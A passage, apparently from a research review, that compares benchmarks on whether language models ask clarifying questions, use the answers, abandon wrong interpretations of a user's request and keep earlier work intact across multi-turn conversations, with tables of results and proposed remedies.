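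GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at working out the rest of what a user wants from a few answers, which would fit the prediction view. Its document was also the best of the six when the models asked no questions. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol also played the user, and a model may find its own phrasing easy to interpret. Having a different model play the user would help separate the two explanations.

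Asking questions still helped, raising the average document score across the six models from 0.212 to 0.494. The average also varied with the kind of user, from 0.433 with the vague user to 0.609 with the precise one. The clinic owner is probably closer to the vague user, and concrete options like those Kim and colleagues tested might get more information from him than 15 rounds of questions.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 6,120 short dialogues that start with an ambiguous request. At each turn, the model chose whether to ask another question or answer. The table gives the share of correct choices for six of the models.

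| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 87.4% | 50.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 78.9% | 59.0% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 83.1% | 64.2% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 64.4% | 79.7% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models increasingly answer too soon as a dialogue goes on, and that larger models do this less. Both conclusions are somewhat too broad. Three of the ten models, including the Claude and Gemini models in the table, did better on the third turn than on the second. Larger versions of Qwen and Llama did better than smaller ones on later turns, but the small Qwen beat the large one on the first turn.

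The dialogues had a third turn only when the user's reply was vague, irrelevant, contradictory or false, and the right choice then was generally to ask again. A model that always asked would therefore score close to 100% on that turn, and Gemini's results suggest that it leaned towards asking. When the user declined to say more or told the model to get on with it, Gemini chose correctly only 14.5% of the time. The small Qwen chose correctly 72.9% of the time in those cases, but it tended to answer whatever the user said, so neither model showed that it could tell when to stop asking.

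In SWE-Clar, models from 2026 tended to stop asking questions too early. By the time they ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed between 33.6% and 53.7% of the requirements that were hidden at the start, depending on the model. (These averages leave out unusually short and long conversations.) The agents didn't need the client to spell out all the rest, because they could work some out from the files, and partly explained requirements didn't count as disclosed. But Luna stopped even though it could ask unlimited questions without penalty and would have passed another 26 tasks in 100 with the complete requirements.

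### Using the answer

Two studies from 2026 put the main weakness later, after the user has replied. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on conversations about company accounts. Before training, the models almost never asked about an ambiguous question. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask in 68% and 71% of cases. But when they did ask, their final answer was right only 28% and 18% of the time. Multiplying the two steps gives the overall success rate on ambiguous questions:

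0.68 × 0.28 = 19% for the Llama model, and 0.71 × 0.18 = 13% for the Qwen model

Su and Healey's figures don't fully support their conclusion that interpreting the user's reply is the critical gap. If the model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", so the model still lacked the fact it needed. They acknowledge that a wrong question can cause a wrong answer. The answers also often required arithmetic on figures from a table, which a small model may get wrong even when the question is clear. To isolate how well the models use the reply, they would need to test them on the same questions with the missing detail included from the start.

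In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) more cleanly separated detecting missing information from what happens next. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the conversation still lacked information. When the classifier indicated that it did, the system made the model ask a question. They compared the classifier with a perfect detector, which used the task's design to identify when information was missing. The table shows how often four small open models finished with a correct result in the 423 test conversations.

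| Policy | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as usual | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Ask when the detector finds a gap | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Ask when there really is a gap | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Ask until the user has nothing left to add | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
| Restate all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

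Replacing the real detector with a perfect one raised scores by less than 8 points for every model, and Qwen still did worse than it did with ordinary replies. Kamiński and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining problem is mostly how models use a clarification. The gain from restating the user's messages is consistent with this, since restating adds no information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

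But these conversations were sharded, so even a model that never asked had the whole request by the end. Asking could change only the order in which details arrived and whether the model had already committed to an answer. Detection would matter more for the clinic owner, who types one line and adds nothing unless the model asks.

SWE-Clar allows a fairer comparison of the two losses because Li and colleagues recorded which requirements the client had disclosed in full. Between 5.6% (Astra) and 17.9% (Luna) of the agents' quiz answers about those requirements were wrong or incomplete. The client never fully disclosed roughly half to two-thirds of the hidden requirements. On these jobs, the agents missed more information because they didn't ask enough than because they misunderstood what they were told. The small models in the other two studies may be worse at using answers, or their tasks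 may have made answers harder to use.

An agent that understands a requirement can still fail to build it. In SWE-Clar, agents answered the quiz correctly but wrote failing software for between 6.1% and 7.8% of all requirements. On one task, Luna correctly answered that badly formed records should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted the input to a list, which turned a badly formed record into a valid empty list, so the program raised no error.

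Writing down the requirements before starting may help. Chen and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, build software from the request alone, from a requirements document the model wrote without asking questions, and from one it wrote after asking questions.

| Type of software | Request only | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
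| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

The middle column contains no new information from the user. Results improved over the first column because the model used details that it could already infer but had not been using, much as GPT-3 had abilities that an ordinary prompt did not elicit. For apps and websites, the answers to questions then added more than the writing did.

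### How people compare

The most useful human comparison comes from the conversations between real clients and freelancers that supplied all 512 of SWE-Clar's requirements. Each requirement was either stated in those conversations or could be inferred from them. The agents got full statements of a third to a half of the hidden requirements. The comparison favors the freelancers, because the researchers chose jobs with at least eight milestones, and a freelancer on such a job can show the client unfinished work and hear what is wrong with it.

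When clients in those exchanges revealed requirements after the first request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the recorded period. Early questions can therefore get most of what is missing. The remaining 30% or so came later, perhaps because the freelancer asked later or because the client hadn't thought of them until there was something to look at. The records don't show which. If clients often need to see some work first, an agent that has to finish asking before it starts could never get all the requirements, however good its questions were.

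*SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares models with experts at noticing what a plan leaves out. Agents received design proposals for five open-source projects, including the programming language Rust, along with the code and the record of earlier proposals. They had to list omissions, ambiguities and errors, and the researchers checked these lists against what human reviewers had said at the time. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 44.4%.

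The 44.4% score is a lower bound on how many real problems the agents found, because valid objections that no reviewer raised earned no credit. Reviewers also disagree about what matters, so a second group of human experts would not have scored 100% either. Hamblin and colleagues describe this as an early version and plan to add a human baseline. Until they do, we can't tell whether 44.4% is well below what an expert would score or close to it.

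Bila and colleagues' block-building task is still the closest comparison of how often people and models ask questions. GPT-5.1 asked far less often than the people who asked at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked far more often. Dingemanse and colleagues measured the rate of repair in casual conversation, so their figure is little help in judging a coding agent.

A better test would give experienced freelancers the same short request and simulated client as the agents, with the same rule against contact once they start building. The benchmark would also have to give Astra and the other strong models complete requirements, as Li and colleagues did for Luna and Flash. Comparing how much of the gap people and models each close by asking would then show whether stronger models are catching up with people at asking, or only getting better at building.

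## Whether models give up a wrong interpretation

A model that guesses wrong can still deliver what the user wants if it drops the guess when the conversation contradicts it. Suppose the clinic owner gets a page where patients book confirmed times, and replies that the receptionist likes to phone people back first. He hasn't asked for a change, but his remark suggests that patients should only be able to request times. A model that understood this would replace the booking step with a request form, remove the automatic confirmation and leave the rest of the page alone.

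If better prediction is enough, newer models should get steadily better at giving up a wrong interpretation, because the user's remark is one more clue to what he means. But if models have to learn this through practice in conversation, they could become much better at building pages without getting any better at correcting their misunderstandings.

### Two kinds of backtracking

In research on language models, "backtracking" usually means abandoning a line of reasoning. *Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before they answer, and when one approach fails, they often go back and try another.

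Models learned to abandon a bad approach largely from problems with checkable answers. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with reviving interest in training that rewards a model only for its final answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. If attempts that abandon a bad approach succeed more often, training reinforces abandoning it, so nobody has to show the model when to change course.

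Copying good solutions may not teach a model to give up a wrong approach. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats reasoning as finding a way through a network of paths. A model that learns only from the shortest routes never sees a dead end, so it may not learn how to leave one, and its search can take exponentially long. If it learns from its own attempts instead, it runs into dead ends and earns a reward when it gets out and reaches the goal. The proof and the experiments both use a simplified puzzle, so they explain how the skill could arise but not how much of a real model's skill comes from this kind of training.

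Researchers disagree about whether this training creates the skill or brings out one the model already had. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* cites evidence that base models, given many attempts, solve at least as many problems as versions trained with rewards. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models that had already learned to backtrack found new strategies after training with rewards, while models that had not learned to backtrack made limited or mixed gains.

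When models switch answers while reasoning, they often correct a mistake. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason in internal states instead of written text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. Of these switches, 72% were away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% ended on the right answer.

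In Liu and colleagues' formula, all of this improves execution. An arithmetic mistake often shows up in the problem itself, because two results disagree or an answer fails a check. But a booking page built on a wrong interpretation can pass every test. Only the user's reaction shows that it is wrong, and the model then has to change the weight it gives to each intent.

A model could be very good at abandoning failed reasoning and still keep a wrong interpretation. Laban and colleagues found that the two reasoning models in their test, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance in sharded conversations as the others. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

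### How an early guess survives

Laban and colleagues describe the overall loss in sharded conversations as a fall from 90% to 65%. These round figures give a relative loss of 28%, which understates the 39% average in their own table.

They ran every instruction ten times in each setting to separate ability from reliability. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, and its *unreliability* is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only five when the details arrive one at a time. Its average score falls from 100 to 50 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100 because its better runs still succeed.

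Across the 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% in conversation and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. However, when a task is scored only as right or wrong, this method counts most of a large fall in the success rate as unreliability, so the 16% figure doesn't mean that the models were nearly as capable as before.

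Laban and colleagues identified four causes:

- The models proposed complete answers too early and filled the missing details with assumptions.
- They relied too much on their own earlier answers, including wrong ones, and produced bloated revisions of them.
- They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between.
- They wrote long replies, which probably introduced more assumptions and drew attention away from what the user had said.

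Together, these causes could explain why the same conversation sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A model that happens to wait until it learns that the snowballs melt before answering has no earlier answer to correct, while one that has already answered "three hours" may adjust that figure instead of starting again. Huang, Choshen and colleagues partly restored a model's accuracy by deleting its earlier answers, which supports the second cause more directly than transcripts can.

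Making the models less random did not solve the problem. When Laban and colleagues set randomness to zero, the unreliability of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fell by 50% to 80% for full instructions. In sharded conversations, where the instructions arrive piece by piece, around 30% unreliability remained even when the simulated user's randomness was also zero. Tiny variations persist at that setting and can grow over several turns.

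### When the user changes the request

The user in a sharded conversation wants the same thing throughout, so the model only has to drop assumptions of its own. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested conversations in which the intent itself changes. They used three kinds of change, which they illustrate with someone looking for a restaurant in New York:

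- In a *reveal*, the user adds a detail, such as being vegan.
- In a *revision*, the user replaces a detail, such as New York with Brooklyn.
- In a *switch*, the user moves on to a related task, such as booking a table, and expects the earlier details to carry over.

The researchers built each conversation backwards from an existing problem with a known solution. To create a revision, a language model replaced one detail with a wrong value, which the user gives first and later corrects. To create a switch, it invented an earlier task that shared some details with the original problem. Every conversation ends with the user wanting what the original problem required, so the original checker can score the final result.

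The main test included two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven messages. It used 200 grade-school arithmetic problems, 100 database queries, 100 difficult web-search questions and 50 software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each cell gives the score with the whole problem in one message, the score in conversation, and the relative loss.

| Task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
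|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 98.0 → 82.0 (16.3%) | 99.0 → 83.0 (16.2%) | 99.0 → 80.5 (18.7%) |
| Databases | 72 → 66 (8.3%) | 77 → 61 (20.8%) | 80 → 71 (11.3%) |
| Search | 49 → 34 (30.6%) | 53 → 50 (5.7%) | 65 → 57 (12.3%) |
| Software | 72 → 0 (100%) | 80 → 62 (22.5%) | 86 → 80 (7.0%) |

The first step in the apparent rapid progress on software is weak evidence about interpretation. GPT-5.1 scored zero because it used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per message, mostly searching through files. Two other models also scored zero. DeepSeek V3.2, which the researchers allowed 200 calls, lost nothing.

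The second step is more informative but uses only 50 tasks. GPT-5.2 fell from 40 solved bugs to 31, and GPT-5.5 fell from 43 to 40. With so few tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The three models' arithmetic scores in conversation are too close to separate, even with 200 problems. All three were nearly perfect when they got the problem in one message, so the loss comes from the conversation and not from the difficulty of the arithmetic. The database and search results go up and down from one model to the next. The table is evidence against the idea that each new model will lose less of its performance in every kind of conversation, and equally against the idea that the loss stays fixed however much models improve. OpenAI may also have trained the three models differently for long coding sessions,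 which would raise the software score without making the models better at understanding users in general.

Separate tests of each kind of change show where GPT-5.5 loses its points:

| Conversation | Arithmetic | Databases | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
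| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions are the closest of the three to giving up a wrong interpretation, and they hurt GPT-5.5's performance very little. Compared with working from a single message, it lost two points on arithmetic and solved two more software bugs. Most of the arithmetic loss came from switches. On search, however, reveals alone lowered its score by 19 points, more than all six changes together. This is odd enough to suggest that samples of 100 give quite noisy results.

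After each message in the arithmetic conversations, Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches. So the model usually registers the new value when a user says plainly that a detail has changed, but it has more trouble deciding which parts of an earlier task still apply to a new one.

One of the database conversations shows why this is difficult. The user asks for a list of certain bank customers, then writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The model has to carry over the conditions that the customers are women, were born before 1950 and live in the district of Sokolov. Tack and colleagues used another language model to check that facts from the earlier tasks didn't change the final answer. They did not report how well people follow the same conversations,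 so some switches may confuse people too.

The number of messages does not seem to cause the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on arithmetic in four-message conversations and 87.5% when the researchers padded the conversations to seven messages by repeating earlier ones. When the seven messages contained more changes instead of repeats, it scored 82.0%.

Turning on reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.1 scored 82.0% on arithmetic conversations with reasoning on and 83.0% with it off. On databases, it scored 66% with reasoning on and 64% with it off. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of backtracking, since extra reasoning gives the model more chances to catch a faulty calculation but no new evidence about what the user wants.

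GPT-5.5's result on software revisions is encouraging because the model had already edited files before the user corrected the request. But each revision replaced only one value, whereas changing from confirmed times to request forms in the clinic example would affect the calendar, the emails and the cancellation rules. The tests also check whether the final program behaves correctly, so they could miss harmless-looking leftovers from the earlier version, such as an unused setting.

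### Keeping the work that was right

When the receptionist corrected her mistake about Dr Osei's Thursdays, she left six patients' appointments unchanged because they were right under both interpretations. A model that revises its work can instead change something it should have kept.

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 542 short programming tasks and six models. After a model wrote a function, it received seven follow-up requests for changes, such as rejecting invalid input, accepting numbers written as text, and making the program faster. Earlier requirements still applied, and the researchers reran the original tests after every turn.

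In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, behaviour that worked at the start later broke. GPT-4o passed 90.2% of the original tests after the first message and 72.4% after the eighth. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 87.6% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 76.1% to 31.6%. For most models, the largest drop came at the second or third message.

Four people classified 384 failures. In 55.7% of them, new code conflicted with what was already there, while in 21.1% the model dropped or only partly kept an earlier requirement. In the most common kind of conflict, a model told to reject invalid input also rejected input that the original task allowed. For example, a model told to block fake phone numbers on a clinic's booking page might also block real foreign ones.

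Ma and colleagues conclude that models rarely restore lost behaviour on their own, but their figures show some recovery. Qwen3-32B fell to 49.5% at the third message but was back to 66.5% by the sixth, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 24.7% to 56.8% over the same period. Both then fell again. The messages hadn't mentioned the faults, and it isn't clear whether the models detected them or happened to write better code on the next attempt.

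The tasks are short functions and the models are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current coding agents. The difference between conflict and forgetting is more likely to last, because a longer memory would help only with forgetting.

### Looking things up during a conversation

If a system searches for documents before answering, a half-finished question may also bring up the wrong documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 questions that each required several facts, and scored each response by how closely its wording matched the correct answer's.

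Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the question arrived in pieces and the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. Better search would not remove the whole loss. Even in cases where the system found every necessary document both in conversation and when given the whole question at once, its answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

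Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored on average only 0.7 points lower in conversation than when the question came in one message. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores in both settings, dropped 5.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points more than Gemma when the question came in one message, but the two were about level in conversation. Staying on track in conversation is therefore partly separate from general ability, and at least one model can do it on questions like these.

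Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled in conversation, so a user would notice more variation than the average suggests. The study also counted the best answer a model gave at any point, so a model could score well without ending on that answer. The loss could be larger for someone who acts on the model's last answer.

### Restating the conversation and other remedies

When a model loses track of what the user wants, the user can remind it. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder, restating all the details in a last message and repeating them in every new message.

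| Model | Ordinary conversation | Details repeated every turn | Details restated at the end | All details in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

*Found in Conversation* (2026), which proposes a way for models to train themselves for such conversations, measures a remedy by the share of the loss it recovers. Full recovery means matching the score a model gets when all the details are in one message. Repeating the details every turn recovered 34% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for GPT-4o. Restating them at the end recovered 47% and 55%, but an assistant can't usually tell which message will be the last.

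Reminders leave the model's earlier answers in the conversation, which may be why they recover only part of the loss. Liu and colleagues' transcript rewriter removed those answers and recovered slightly more, though on different models. Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a stronger reminder, a correct summary of what the user currently wanted with every outdated detail removed. After two switches, the summary raised the model's database score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached from a single message. Since the model didn't have to infer what the user wanted, the remaining five-point gap probably reflects interference from the old conversation.

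In systems that look up documents, restating the details worked best when the search method first picked out names and keywords from the question. Restating them recovered only part of the loss when the method searched on the user's exact wording.

The method in *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) labels each earlier message by how relevant it seems to the task, then shows the model the labelled history before its final answer. This improved average scores in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%. The models were older, including GPT-4o-mini, and some of the gain may come from restating the history rather than from the labels. In one worked example, the method marks the user's actual question as "uncertain". It also rates relevance mostly by similarity to the goal, which wouldn't help when a user changes "New York" to "Brooklyn", because both are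 equally relevant to finding a restaurant.

Ma and colleagues found that, in programming, rerunning the original tests after each change worked much better than giving the model a recap of earlier requirements. If the new code passed fewer tests than before, their procedure restored the last working version of the code and gave the model one more try.

| Model | Remedy | Tests passed at first | Tests passed at the end | Points lost |
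|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Test and go back | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Test and go back | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 |

The recap reduced DeepSeek-V3's loss by less than one point. It looks more useful than it was because the model happened to start from a higher score in the runs with a remedy. One would expect such a small effect if most failures are conflicts rather than lapses of memory.

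Going back to a working version resembles what the receptionist did, but here the procedure used tests to detect that something was wrong. It chose between attempts using the same tests that produced the final score. The clinic owner has no tests for what he wants, and any that a model wrote for him would be based on the model's own interpretation.

Training may eventually reduce the need for such procedures. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on arithmetic conversations in which the request changed, and rewarded it for the correct final answer. In fewer than 50 training steps, its score in conversation rose from 64% to 76%, while its score on single messages rose from 94% to 95%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 19 while the model's arithmetic barely improved, which supports training in conversation. The test used the same kind of problem and scripted user as the training,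 so we don't yet know whether the skill carries over to a booking page.

### Whether scripted users distort the results

In most of these tests, the user follows a plan whatever the model does. In Tack and colleagues' test, the user mostly sends prepared messages. In Laban and colleagues' test, the user is a language model that picks which detail to reveal next, but its job doesn't include objecting to mistakes. A real user who saw "three hours" might say at once that the snowballs are melting, as Annie did when Zebrach answered the wrong question. Scripted users don't give that help, so in this respect the tests make the problem look worse than it is. The tests also penalise models that ask good questions, because a fixed script can't answer them.

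Other features of the scripts make the problem look smaller. The users always supply every detail in the end, never give up, and never accept a wrong result by overlooking the error. Tack and colleagues' user also announces corrections with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", which the clinic owner doesn't do when remarking on the receptionist. The closest test of indirect evidence is the block-building task with Literal Lisa, where models saw the correct structure after every attempt and still mostly kept their usual reading of her instructions.

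Laban and colleagues expected scores to drop further with real users. That seems right for users who only hint at mistakes or fail to notice them, but less so for those who check each reply and object clearly. The scripted tests are a fair measure of whether a model follows an explicit correction, and newer models do this fairly well. But the tests don't reliably show whether a model can tell from someone's reaction that it has misunderstood.

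Handling an explicit correction can also take more than replacing one value with another. A clinic owner might consider letting patients cancel online and then decide against it. A model that always adopts the latest suggestion would pass a test made up only of revisions but get this case wrong. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) sets up matched conversations in which the user proposes a change and then either accepts or rejects it. The user then reveals another detail, so the model has to keep following the decision while it handles something else.

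*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) started from failures in real conversations with a Chinese chatbot. It examined 1,875 conversations that a filter had picked out as likely to contain a problem, and found a problem in 1,354 of them. Of those, 643 (47.5%) matched one of six kinds of failure, including using outdated values, forgetting an early constraint and acting before the user's conditions were met. Because the conversations were filtered, these figures don't measure how often such failures occur, but they do show that the failures also happen outside artificial scripts.

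The researchers then wrote 209 new conversations of 12 to 76 turns based on these failures. In one, a user sets a subscription price at 99 a month, with a 20% discount for paying annually, then changes the monthly price and later goes back to 99. The model must also restore the annual price to 950.40, which requires finding and undoing work that depended on the change.

GPT-5.5 did best of 22 model configurations, but only 41.1% of its replies met every requirement. The score is low partly because Ye and colleagues chose tasks that models tended to fail, and a single task could have as many as 176 requirements. They also didn't test the models with the same information in one message, so we can't tell how often a model lost track of what the user wanted and how often it failed to carry it out. *TurnFlow* (2026) includes a check that would help separate these two kinds of failure. It condenses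 each conversation that a model consistently fails into a single message and tests whether the model then succeeds.

The newest OpenAI model in the tests by Ye and colleagues and by Tack and colleagues is GPT-5.5. Neither test includes GPT-6 Astra, which did best at asking clients questions in SWE-Clar, so the latest models may already handle explicit changes better than the models tested.
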